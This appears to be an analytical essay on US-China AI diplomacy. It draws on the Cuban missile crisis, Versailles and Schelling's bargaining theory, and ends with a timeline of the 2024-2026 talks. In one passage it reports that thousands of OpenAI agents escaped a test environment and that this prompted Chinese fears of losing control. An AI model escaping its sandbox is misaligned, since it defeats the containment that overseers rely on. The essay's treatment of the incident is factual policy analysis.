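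Kennedy kept the missile trade secret partly because Turkey belonged to NATO, and an open trade would have led the other allies to think Washington might bargain away their defences too. He and his brother clearly also feared for their reputations at home. They could hide the concession because removing some missiles from Turkey several months later could pass for routine military business. A president who secretly relaxed chip controls in exchange for an AI agreement would find the concession harder to hide, since companies would have to apply for licences and Congress would ask why they were getting them.

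Khrushchev also kept the secret, so the world saw him retreat in exchange for only a vague promise about Cuba. No American president would have wanted to face voters after that, but Khrushchev didn't have to, and he stayed in power for almost two more years.

Khrushchev's colleagues removed him on 14 October 1964. Two weeks later NZPA-Reuter reported that the party was circulating a 40-page dossier of 29 charges against him, and listed the 19 most important. One was that he had made errors over Cuba and in the Suez crisis of 1956. Six others concerned foreign policy or relations with allied states, including a feud with Mao and a habit of taking decisions without the foreign ministry. The remaining 12 were mostly about domestic matters, including a crisis in farming, confused economic planning, nepotism and the wrong type of apartment block.

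Cuba probably did Khrushchev some harm without being decisive. According to a newspaper report, *KHRUSHCHEV VOTED OUT BY REDS SECRETLY* (1964), some observers at the time thought his handling of China had tipped the balance. The dossier also included accusations that he had sacked many officials and destroyed trust inside the party, which gave insiders a personal reason, unrelated to Cuba, to want him gone.

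It is also unclear which part of the Cuban affair Khrushchev's colleagues held against him. Party agitators reportedly criticised him for putting the missiles there. His colleague Dmitry Polyansky drafted a longer indictment, which also blamed him for damaging Soviet prestige by retreating. Senior colleagues knew about the promise on Turkey, so they could judge the bargain on its real terms, but many seem to have thought he should never have needed one. A Chinese leader who agreed to limit AI after a reckless race might likewise be criticised as much for the race as for the agreement.

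The crisis also shows how an autocrat can accept a rival's word without much trust. Khrushchev had only an oral promise, which Robert Kennedy refused to put on paper. But the alternative might have been nuclear war, and Washington did remove the Jupiters in the spring of 1963. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet had such an urgent reason to accept a promise about AI that it cannot check. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), another Economist article, quotes Jiang Tianjiao, an AI specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, who suggests that concrete steps between the two countries might "need some accident or crisis".

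### Versailles and the unequal treaties

China's own history has a better example of public anger. China joined the First World War on the Allied side in 1917 and sent more than 100,000 labourers to Europe. Many educated Chinese believed Woodrow Wilson's talk of self-determination and expected the peace conference to return the territory Germany had held in Shandong province. In the spring of 1919 the Allies gave Germany's rights there to Japan. The public then learned that the Beijing government had undermined China's case in 1918 by secretly accepting Japanese terms in Shandong while borrowing money from Japan.

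On 4 May about 3,000 students marched in Beijing and burned the house of Cao Rulin, a minister they blamed for the dealings with Japan. The police arrested some of them, and protests spread to other cities. In June, workers and merchants in Shanghai went on strike. The government released the students and dismissed Cao and two other officials, and on 28 June China's delegates refused to sign the Treaty of Versailles.

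The protesters began by objecting to a foreign injustice and within days were attacking their own government for its part in that injustice. But that government was unusually weak. Warlords controlled much of the country, and officials in Beijing could not stop newspapers in Shanghai from spreading the news. Xi has a far stronger police force and a censorship system that can delete a call to protest within minutes. In 2001 his predecessors prevented demonstrations over the collision near Hainan without much difficulty. So an AI agreement is unlikely to set off a repeat of 1919, though Chinese leaders may still avoid a deal that carries even a small risk of one. Several founders of the Communist Party took part in the 1919 movement, and the party teaches it as part of its own origins.

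The party also teaches the history of the "unequal treaties", which Britain, the United States and other powers obtained from a weak China after the Opium Wars. The Treaty of Nanjing in 1842 gave Hong Kong Island to Britain and opened five ports to foreign trade. Later agreements limited Chinese tariffs and exempted foreigners from Chinese courts. Schools and museums present these treaties as the start of a "century of humiliation" that ended when the party took power in 1949. The government began to emphasize this story more in the early 1990s, after the Tiananmen protests.

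According to *MAD problem*, this history has made officials wary of agreements that could slow China's development or lock it into second-tier status. Critics could easily compare a cap on computing power to the unequal treaties of the nineteenth century, especially if it let American inspectors into Chinese data centres. The comparison would be weaker if Chinese inspectors could also enter American ones, since those treaties were unequal because they imposed obligations on only one side.

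China has accepted limits despite the memory of the treaties. It gave up land in most of its border disputes, and it admits international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The party controls how schools and newspapers tell the story, so it can decide which agreements to compare with the Treaty of Nanjing. This control gives Xi some protection from the public but less from officials who believe the story, and it doesn't help him if he believes the story himself.

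### Chinese views of the United States

Chinese views of the United States have improved recently but remain unfavourable. In a 2025 survey by a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, respondents rated the United States about 2.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, up from about 1.9 the year before. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, that is a rise from the low twenties to about 35, close to the 39 that Americans gave China in 2026. The two publics therefore seem to dislike each other's countries to a similar degree.

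Many Chinese people suspected American motives before the dispute over chips. In 2016, the last time Pew published a survey of China, half of respondents had a favourable view of the United States, but 52 percent thought it was trying to stop China from becoming as powerful. Washington's 2022 ban on exporting the best AI chips to China gave people who already believed this a good example of containment.

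All of these figures call for some caution. Foreign pollsters in China have to work through licensed local companies and submit their questions for approval. Online surveys overrepresent young, educated city dwellers. Respondents may also hide what they think. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this by asking about support for the Communist Party in two ways. When asked directly, more than 90 percent of people expressed support. The researchers also gave people lists of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal an opinion on any single statement. By this measure, support was between 50 and 70 percent.

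Chinese respondents risk less by giving their opinion of the United States than their opinion of the party, so their answers are probably less distorted. The distortion could run in either direction, since disliking America is the safe answer when state media are hostile, and a milder view becomes safe when Xi is preparing to meet the American president. Some of the recent improvement in views of the United States may reflect this change in tone. Even so, it suggests that Xi can get much of the public to go along when he wants calmer relations.

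### Why Beijing held back from Nvidia's chips

American export controls have affected the views of officials and experts more clearly than those of the public. China has about one-seventh of America's computing power, according to an estimate in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Chinese officials have often demanded looser controls as a condition for talking about AI. People familiar with the 2024 Geneva talks told The Economist that the Chinese side would not discuss AI safety unless Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips.

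It is therefore surprising that Beijing hesitated when Washington offered some. Around the time of the May 2026 summit, Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. By late May, no chips had arrived. Trump said China had not approved the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that this confuses cause and effect. American rules required the chips to pass through the United States for testing and gave the US government a share of the revenue. Chinese officials worried that someone might tamper with the chips or install a backdoor during testing. Paying the share could look like accepting Washington's right to set the terms for China's computing industry. The Fudan researchers expect China to reject such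 "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair access, and to avoid building critical infrastructure on supplies that Washington could cut off.

Leading Chinese AI firms, however, wanted the H200s, particularly for work that domestic chips could not yet do, a contributor to the DigiChina forum reports. Officials who wanted faster development had reason to let them buy the chips. Security hawks would accept American chips only as a short-term measure until China had its own supply. Another contributor adds that Nvidia's chips depend on factories in Taiwan, which makes relying on them still more awkward for Beijing.

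The government slowed the purchases, and the firms could do little about it. Beijing's reluctance complicates selectorate theory's prediction that an autocrat will welcome benefits he can share among supporters. The chips became less useful as rewards once officials suspected that Washington might tamper with them or stop selling them. In terms of the earlier calculation, the benefit of 50 was real, but officials doubted they would receive it.

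The hesitation does not prove that hawks were restraining Xi. He has made technological self-reliance one of his main goals, so they may have been carrying out his policy. Commercial reasons also mattered. Chinese AI chips made up more than 41 percent of domestic shipments in 2025, according to Fudan University, and large imports of H200s would have taken sales from Chinese chipmakers. An outsider who sees only slow purchases cannot tell how much of the delay came from distrust and how much from protecting the domestic industry.

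### Safety talks as containment

The same suspicion affects talks about safety. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise (Thorbecke, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, 2026). Many Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) thought Washington wanted to talk because China was catching up. The columnist Chen Xia dismissed the American approach as a midterm election manoeuvre and predicted "toothless" clauses on risk and no concessions on technology.

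On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI. He also wanted to block sales of chip-making equipment to China and stop Chinese firms from using American data centres remotely. Chinese state media called the slowdown a ploy. Amodei may have been sincere, but even a Chinese official who believed him could see that the whole package would leave China further behind.

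Tong Zhao, a specialist in nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, told Panda (2020), in *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control*, that most Chinese strategists have little experience of arms control and regard it as a tool the stronger side uses to undermine the security of the weaker. He said American withdrawals from earlier treaties had strengthened their belief that Washington was insincere. A War on the Rocks article tracing a decade of Chinese assessments also finds that many experts see American proposals on nuclear weapons as a trap to lock in superiority. In 2026 Zhao told The Economist that Chinese strategists were generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart.

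Zhao also described several groups inside the Chinese bureaucracy that could each veto an arms control proposal, which makes it hard for the government to agree on what it would accept. Xi could presumably overrule any of them. But he depends on them for advice, and if nearly all the advice he gets is that a cap is a trap, he may refuse one even if nobody threatens him.

This wariness is surprising, because a common cap would restrict the leading country more than the one behind. The strategists seem to object that the stronger country will write the rules, cheat more successfully or abandon the agreement once it has served its purpose. A Chinese government that felt more equal might worry less about all three. Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* describes similar reasoning about nuclear weapons, with Beijing refusing to negotiate while it builds a force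 large enough to make Washington treat it as a peer.

There are signs of this change in AI. An adviser to the Chinese government told The Economist that Beijing might no longer need to link AI talks to chip supplies, because Chinese laboratories had released a run of impressive models since April. Fear of the technology is growing too. Contributors to the DigiChina forum recall that Chinese officials first treated Anthropic's hacking-capable model Mythos as hype or a pretext for restrictions. The officials later worried that such systems could leave Chinese networks exposed. In September a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI revealed that thousands of its agents had escaped a test environment. That fear raises the benefit of a deal in the calculation. If the benefit rose from 50 to 80, Beijing would sign with only a 25 percent chance that the United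 States would comply.

### Calm abroad and recognition as an equal

Some analysts think Xi has more room to compromise than this suspicion implies. Legarda and Gunter (2026), in *Xi seeks to buy time as he meets Trump in Beijing*, argue that he mainly wants stable relations with Washington while China becomes more self-reliant. In their view, even a marginal deal that required Beijing to give something up would count as a victory if it prevented new tariffs or export controls. They expected him to offer purchases of American goods or looser controls on rare earths, partly because he could tighten the controls again later.

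Their argument works well for agreements that require little. Beijing has to do so little for the incident channel that it is worth having even if Washington proves unreliable, and the two governments agreed to it within weeks of the warnings about containment. The argument works less well for a cap on computing power. Xi wants time to catch up, and he would gain little from a calm period if China had promised not to catch up during it.

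Xi could also present an agreement as proof that the United States now accepts China as an equal. The Fudan researchers already read the May summit this way, saying the United States had publicly acknowledged China as a peer for the first time. After the September visit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, described AI as a "new frontier" for cooperation and called for the two countries to jointly install guardrails and brakes, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). Presenting a cap as an agreement between equals would let Xi answer the most damaging criticism a Chinese critic could make, that it is an unequal treaty.

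American officials may make that freedom hard for Chinese leaders to keep. At the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that the Chinese were "substantially behind". He was speaking partly to Americans who might see the talks as a sign of weakness. But Chinese officials could read his remarks too, and those who already suspected a trap now had a reason to wait until China had caught up.

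## Whether a negotiator with tied hands gains or loses

Bessent's boast about the American lead is an example of how a sceptical audience at home can hurt a negotiator, but the same audience may also help. If American politics is the tighter limit on an AI deal, as premise 4 holds, China may have to offer the president better terms to get one.

### The Schelling conjecture

Schelling (1956) explained the idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* with the sale of a house. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. He can say that $16,000 is his final offer, but the seller knows he would rather pay more than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller has to accept $16,000 or keep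 the house.

Political scientists use the name "Schelling conjecture" for the claim that a negotiator with tight domestic limits can get better terms because they can credibly refuse more. Schelling applied it to the American government. Foreign governments may expect a president who is free to concede to do so rather than let the talks fail, but they can't expect this if a law forbids the concession and Congress will not meet in time to change it. He added that negotiators could rule out concessions by arranging to be accused of appeasement if they made any. By this reasoning, senators who call every AI deal a surrender strengthen the president's bargaining position.

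In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a book on game theory, but not the book itself. He then spent five years on foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw it in practice.

In the earlier example, Beijing accepts any deal at 30 or above, the president accepts any deal up to 60, and lower numbers are better for Washington. Suppose the two sides always settle halfway along the range of possible deals:

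| American audience accepts up to | Beijing accepts from | Possible deals | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 30–60 | 45 |
| 35 | 30 | 30–35 | 32.5 |
| 28 | 30 | None | None |
| 50 | 40 | 40–50 | 45 |

An audience that will go no further than 35 improves the settlement for Washington by 12.5 points. If it will go no further than 28, there is no deal, although both leaders want one. In the bottom row, both leaders have tougher audiences than before, and the result is the same as if neither had an audience.

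### When the conjecture holds

The two sides might not split the range evenly. If the leaders would have settled at 45 for some other reason, an audience that rejects everything above 50 makes no difference. Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, turned Putnam's two-level game into a mathematical model and found that domestic limits may or may not add bargaining power. Ratification is a problem only when negotiators are unsure of their own limits, because they may then bring home a deal that fails.

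Iida found that even then, constrained negotiators can do better on average than free ones. In the example, no agreement is as bad for the United States as a deal at 70, so a deal at 45 is a gain of 25 and a deal at 32.5 is a gain of 37.5. If the better deal has an 80 percent chance of ratification, it is worth 30 on average, which is still more than 25. At 50 percent it is worth less than 19, and the country would have been better off with a president who was free to accept 45. In this example, tied hands help only if the chance of ratification is above two-thirds.

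*Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (Milner and Rosendorff, 1997) models a president who negotiates a trade agreement that a legislature must approve. Without an election, the president can use a hawkish legislature to extract concessions, as long as it is not too hawkish. When an election is coming, the president cannot be sure what the next legislature will accept. Greater division between the two branches then makes ratification more likely to fail and reduces the president's influence over the foreign country.

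Two studies suggest that an upcoming election can improve the terms of a deal while making a deal less likely. Rickard (2014), in *International negotiations in the shadow of national elections*, compared loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and usually demands unpopular reforms. Loans negotiated in the six months before a democratic election came with milder demands for labour market reform. But the data cover only loans that governments obtained, so they cannot show how many talks failed. *Negotiating under Political Uncertainty* examines decisions in the European Union (EU) and reports that pending national elections significantly reduced the chances of agreement, most of all when the race was close.

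But formal ratification is rare, and *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) argues that leaders worry more about voters at the next election than about a vote on the agreement itself. In a draft of this work, Melnick and Smith find that hawks agree to more conciliatory deals than doves. This is a drawback of the hawk's advantage, since a president whose supporters would accept almost any deal cannot cite their opposition as a reason to refuse one.

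The other side may have a domestic audience too. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) found that a tightly constrained negotiator does better against one whose constraint is loose or moderate. When the two sides lack information about each other, the result can be the reverse of what Schelling expected. They may also delay so long that both do worse than if neither had been constrained. *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (Iida 1996) found that constraints on both sides tend to produce fairly equal bargains, as in the bottom row of the table.

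The arguments so far assume that the audience accepts any deal above a fixed threshold. A real legislature can reject an acceptable deal because it expects a better one later. In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys models such an audience in talks where every deal is better than none. In this model, the audience usually helps its negotiator if it is more patient than the negotiator and prefers its own side's offer.

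Suppose each leader loses 20 percent of the deal's value with each round of delay, and Beijing makes the first offer. Under the standard bargaining formula Humphreys uses, the two leaders settle at about 47. Now add an American audience that would also accept anything up to 60 but loses only 5 percent of the value each round. Beijing has to satisfy this more patient audience, so the settlement moves to about 36.

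Humphreys also gives an example in which both leaders end up worse off than if they had bargained alone. The audience cares about a second issue and wants an outcome that neither leader likes, and one leader wins the audience's approval by giving way on that issue. Congress could have a similar effect by insisting on an unrelated clause in an AI treaty.

Tied hands therefore have three possible effects:

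| Effect | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Better terms | The other side can see the limit, believes it and still has room to concede |
| No change | The limit excludes only deals the leaders would not have made, or the other side thinks the leader can get round it |
| Breakdown | The two sides' limits don't overlap, or one side misjudges them |

### Tied hands in AI talks

The domestic limits on an American president are easiest for Beijing to see on chips, which most voters and many in Congress want to withhold from China. But Trump allowed sales of the H200 anyway, so Beijing has reason to doubt a president who says Congress would never permit more.

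A president would have even more trouble claiming that voters forbid a cap on computing power, since most of them want slower AI. That preference could weaken the American position. Putnam points out that the other side gains leverage if the public wants an agreement more than its leader does and may punish the leader for refusing one. He thinks American discontent with the Vietnam War clearly affected the terms the Nixon administration accepted in Paris. The Democratic majorities that take over Congress in January 2027 could have a similar effect if they press Trump to accept limits on AI.

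The Senate's two-thirds rule would be a more believable excuse, provided the president really intended to submit a treaty. During the Panama Canal negotiations in the 1970s, Carter's secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the result. The rule matters much less if Beijing expects an executive agreement, which would not need a two-thirds vote.

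Negotiators have a reason to exaggerate their limits, and their foreign counterparts know it. Putnam suggests that a negotiator should ideally claim that the proposed deal will certainly pass at home but a slightly more generous one will not. Carter made such a claim before the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany wanted the United States to import less oil. Ending price controls on American oil would help, but it was unpopular in Congress. Carter sent a leading senator, Robert Byrd, to Bonn beforehand and explained his political problems at length to the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt. Schmidt came to believe that ending the controls immediately was impossible but ending them by 1981 was possible.

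The AI equivalent might be a senior Republican senator who told Chinese officials that a common cap with inspections would pass, but that the same cap with chip sales attached would fail. The polls would support the senator's claim about chip sales. The claim that the cap would pass without them is less certain, because many voters have no settled view of AI policy, and one alarming AI model or report of Chinese cheating could change the minds of those who do. Iida found this kind of uncertainty dangerous. It also gives Beijing a reason to ask for more, since a promise that may fail in Washington is worth less. Putnam notes that a government can even pretend to doubt the other side's promises in order to get a better offer.

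A president can stir up the public to make a limit on concessions more convincing, but may not be able to calm people down afterwards. A president who spends a year calling limits on AI a surrender, in the hope of better terms, will later have to persuade the public to accept some of those limits.

Applied to AI, the models also differ on the important question of who is best able to wait. Chris McGuire writes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that AI models are doubling in capability every four months. At that rate, AI models would be eight times as capable after a year-long ratification fight as those the negotiators had in mind, and the text might no longer fit them. In the example, tied hands gain Washington 12.5 points. If the extra year of unrestricted development adds risk that outweighs this gain, Washington loses by holding out.

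Many people in both countries think that waiting will strengthen their position. American hawks expect export controls to widen the American lead, while Chinese strategists would rather negotiate after catching up. Each group is patient in Humphreys's sense and would make its own negotiator tougher. If both are patient, the two countries will probably go a long time without an agreement, which is a poor outcome if they are wrong about the danger.

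Beijing's domestic limits are harder to judge. Schelling thought that democratic and totalitarian governments might differ in their ability to tie themselves to public opinion. A dictator's claims of domestic pressure are less believable, so the difference should favour Washington, unless American negotiators dismiss a real limit on what Beijing can accept.

The conjecture has some support from talks between allies. Meunier's joint study of trade negotiations between the EU and the United States attributes the EU's frequent successes to institutions that restrict what its negotiators can accept. Those institutions have published rules, and the stakes were commercial. Neither is true of an AI negotiation between rivals, so the conjecture probably holds for little besides chips, where the American limit is visible.

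### How leaders loosen the limit, and what it costs

A president who cannot use the constraint may want to relax it, most directly by compensating the people who object. Obama won votes for New START by agreeing to new weapons, and Carter offered wavering senators public works projects for supporting the Panama Canal Treaty. Putnam argues that such compensation should go to whoever can tip the balance, since money spent on firm supporters or firm opponents is wasted. The foreign government can offer compensation too. Chinese purchases of soybeans from a state with two undecided senators might help an AI treaty more than a larger order from elsewhere. But other senators then learn to hold out for offers of their own. The treaty would also depend on trade, so a dispute over soybeans could end it.

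Reciprocal steps instead let each government show its audience what it got in return. Schelling imagined two projects that each cost 3 and are each worth 2 to A and 4 to B. Neither is worth paying for on A's own account, so B has to pay for both. If B refuses to do one unless A does the other, A pays 3 and receives benefits worth 4, and B's cost falls from 6 to 3. Two AI measures could be linked in the same way, with each government carrying out one that benefits both. A president could then point to what China had done, and the hawk in Mattes and Weeks's experiment gained support when China had done something in return.

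Linking measures also lets the other side make stronger demands. Schelling warned that a negotiator can attach a threat on one subject to a bargain on another, and that a narrow agenda protects against this. If safety talks also cover chips, Beijing can refuse to discuss safety until it gets chips. Small steps are also slow, and each must be visible enough for the other side to check.

Secret talks keep objectors from finding out until the deal is done. Putnam adds that publicity tends to draw in people who have little to lose if the talks fail, which is one reason diplomats like secrecy. Wilson instead toured the country in 1919 to widen support for the Versailles Treaty, and failed. But secrecy removes the advantage Schelling described, because a leader can stake a reputation on refusing to concede only if the public can see both the opening position and the result. A government with no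 critical public of its own therefore gains by keeping the other side's public out. Beijing would have good reason to prefer private talks, and an American president who agreed to them would give up some leverage.

A leader can secretly make a promise that only governments carry out, as Kennedy did when he promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, but a cap on computing power could not stay secret because companies would have to obey it. If a secret promise leaked, opponents would attack the leader for both making the concession and hiding it.

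Vague wording can hide a concession from the public. Schelling called this casuistry. He wrote that negotiators who retreat need a reading of their earlier position that makes the retreat look consistent, and that their opponents can help by supplying one, provided they don't claim victory afterwards. If a president has vowed never to accept foreign control of AI, Chinese diplomats could agree to call a common cap "parallel national standards". But a phrase without a clear definition can't be enforced, and the two governments may later accuse each other of cheating when they simply read the text differently.

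Governments can go further and publish different texts, as they did in 2026, when American documents referred to "super intelligence" and Chinese ones to AI. These differences help as long as they affect only the presentation. Putnam observes that audiences tolerate some difference between what a leader says at home and abroad, but that in the end the policy either changes or it doesn't. Any journalist can translate and compare the two texts. Chinese censors can limit the damage at home, but American critics would quote the Chinese version in the Senate, so the American president faces more of the risk.

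A president can also pair a concession with a tough measure, for example a cap on computing power with new sanctions on chip smugglers. Suppose this raises the American audience's limit from 35 to 45. If Beijing sees the sanctions as coercion, China's floor may rise too, from 30 to 40. The possible deals then run from 40 to 45, a range no wider than before, and the midpoint rises from 32.5 to 42.5. The sanctions have then made the deal easier to defend at home but worse for the country. Quek and Johnston's findings on American threats suggest that this is a real danger.

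Foreign pressure can sometimes help a leader who already wants to concede. At the Bonn summit, Chancellor Schmidt agreed to stimulate West Germany's economy by 1 percent of national income, and President Carter promised to end oil price controls. Putnam's research suggests that some officials in each country already wanted these policies but were outnumbered. Schmidt acted reluctant and let the others push him, and American officials occasionally asked foreigners to press them harder on oil. But this pressure came from allies, and Putnam expects pressure from an adversary to be more likely to cause a backlash. A president who wanted a cap on AI would do better if Britain or Japan asked for it than if China did.

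### The case against signing

The methods above assume that the president has a good deal and needs to make it acceptable. But several American experts think that a binding deal would be a mistake, or that it is too early to seek one.

The R Street Institute advises talking but signing nothing, and bases this on the history of two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers and appeared to work for about a decade. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without limits, after the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and immediately began a huge secret program to develop such weapons. Both times, the countries that kept their word fell behind.

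The institute thinks AI would be worse than either. Inspectors could measure the tonnage of a battleship, but the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable values it learns in training) is a poor guide to what the model can do. Research that complies with a treaty also looks the same as research that breaks it. The institute would accept crisis channels and voluntary norms, and cites the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as useful even though it restricted neither government.

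This argument is about the substance of a treaty, so it does not depend on whether voters or senators are watching. If it is right, an audience that blocks a binding treaty protects the country. It is strongest against limits on what models can do. A cap on computing power would require inspectors to count chips and data centres, which is closer to counting ships, though a government could still hide some of them. The naval treaty is also less discouraging than the institute suggests, because ten years of restraint in AI might be worth a great deal even if it ended badly.

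McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants an agreement eventually but argues that Beijing has no reason to keep one now. He says China is eight months behind the United States and believes it can catch up, so it will refuse limits or break them. He expects Chinese companies to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American ones this year, and they depend heavily on American technology. He thinks the American lead could grow to 18 or 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes in its export controls. Beijing would then have good reason to want even modest limits on American AI. It would also be more likely to comply, because superior American models could help catch it cheating. Until then, he would allow a dialogue that covered only safety and excluded export controls.

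In the example, McGuire's policy is meant to lower Beijing's floor. If the American audience accepts nothing above 28 and pressure moves the floor from 30 to 20, deals between 20 and 28 become possible. This too is an argument about substance, although the policy has the political advantage of looking tough. But the policy could also make a deal harder to reach. Chinese strategists who already suspect a trap may become less willing to sign as the gap widens. Americans with a two-year lead may also see less reason to accept a cap, in which case their own limit would fall along with Beijing's.

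In the Brookings article, MacCarthy and Schonander propose replacing bargaining with regular meetings between government experts on a short list of technical problems, such as hacking, help with making weapons, and failures in critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests models and reduces these risks. Neither side's actions would depend on the other's promises, so neither would be making a concession. Their model is the November 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government favoured this for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it.

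Part of their case is about appearances. They would keep Chinese access to the most advanced American models off the agenda because the idea is now "politically radioactive" in the United States, even though such access might help defend Chinese networks. They also argue that China hawks can support technical talks as long as export controls stay separate, and McGuire's position suggests that some would. Their substantive argument is that experts who meet often can correct mistakes and build enough trust to discuss harder subjects later.

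Their approach would work for measures that each country would want even if the other did nothing, such as better tests for dangerous models. It could not produce a cap on computing power, because a country that stopped at the cap alone would only help its rival. A cap requires each government to get a promise from the other, and the American president would again have to persuade people at home that the promise was worth having.

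## The US–China AI talks of 2024 to 2026 as a test

If American politics constrains an AI deal between the two countries more than Chinese politics does, as premise 4 holds, the talks so far should show signs of it. The United States and China discussed AI at five main meetings between May 2024 and November 2026. They agreed on a dialogue, a warning channel and two general principles about weapons. They did not agree to limit AI development, and neither government has publicly proposed doing so.

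### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House's National Security Council, helped lead an American team that included technical experts. Yang Tao, the foreign ministry official responsible for North America, led a Chinese team of mostly foreign policy officials. In separate accounts published afterwards, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

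On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay that was runner-up for a prize, calls the statement brief and non-binding but says it went further than the two countries had gone on any other common problem in a decade and a half. That comparison seems too generous, since they announced climate targets together in 2014.

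The statement required no new concession from the United States, which had already made the same commitment with Britain and France and had urged China and Russia to follow. China was the side that changed its position. Biden also no longer had to worry about losing votes, because Donald Trump had won the presidential election 11 days earlier.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" between the two countries. In *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by stability. Washington presented the summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine. The leaders also agreed to start AI talks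 between their governments, which would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Officials met in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that they discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these exchanges as part of trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American team, whereas national security staff had handled AI in Geneva.

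Trump did not raise expectations. The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026) reports that on 24 September he posted that super intelligence (SI), his new name for AI, would be "a big topic of discussion". He added that he wanted to leave it where it was. Xi told him that the two sides could continue their dialogue and together guard against the misuse of AI.

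Each government then published its own version of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
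| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The commitments are almost identical. Both governments refer to a "next" exchange, which suggests that they count the New York meeting as the first. The main difference is what they call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed on "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but Xinhua, China's state news agency, uses only "AI" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Beijing either never agreed to the new term or agreed to let the Americans use it.

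Neither government defined what counted as an incident. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear how serious an incident had to be to trigger a warning, or what the warning would contain. Almost two months later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

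AI was also a small part of the visit. Beijing's official list, covered in *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Wang, 2026), includes the AI dialogue alongside tariff cuts, drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. Separately, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected officials in the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also expected each side to be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. The report adds that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.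 ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plans included no commitment to slow AI development.

On Monday 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. Lawder and Chiacu report that the new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent later said this remote access "has been curtailed". The H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence.

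The leaders met anyway and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

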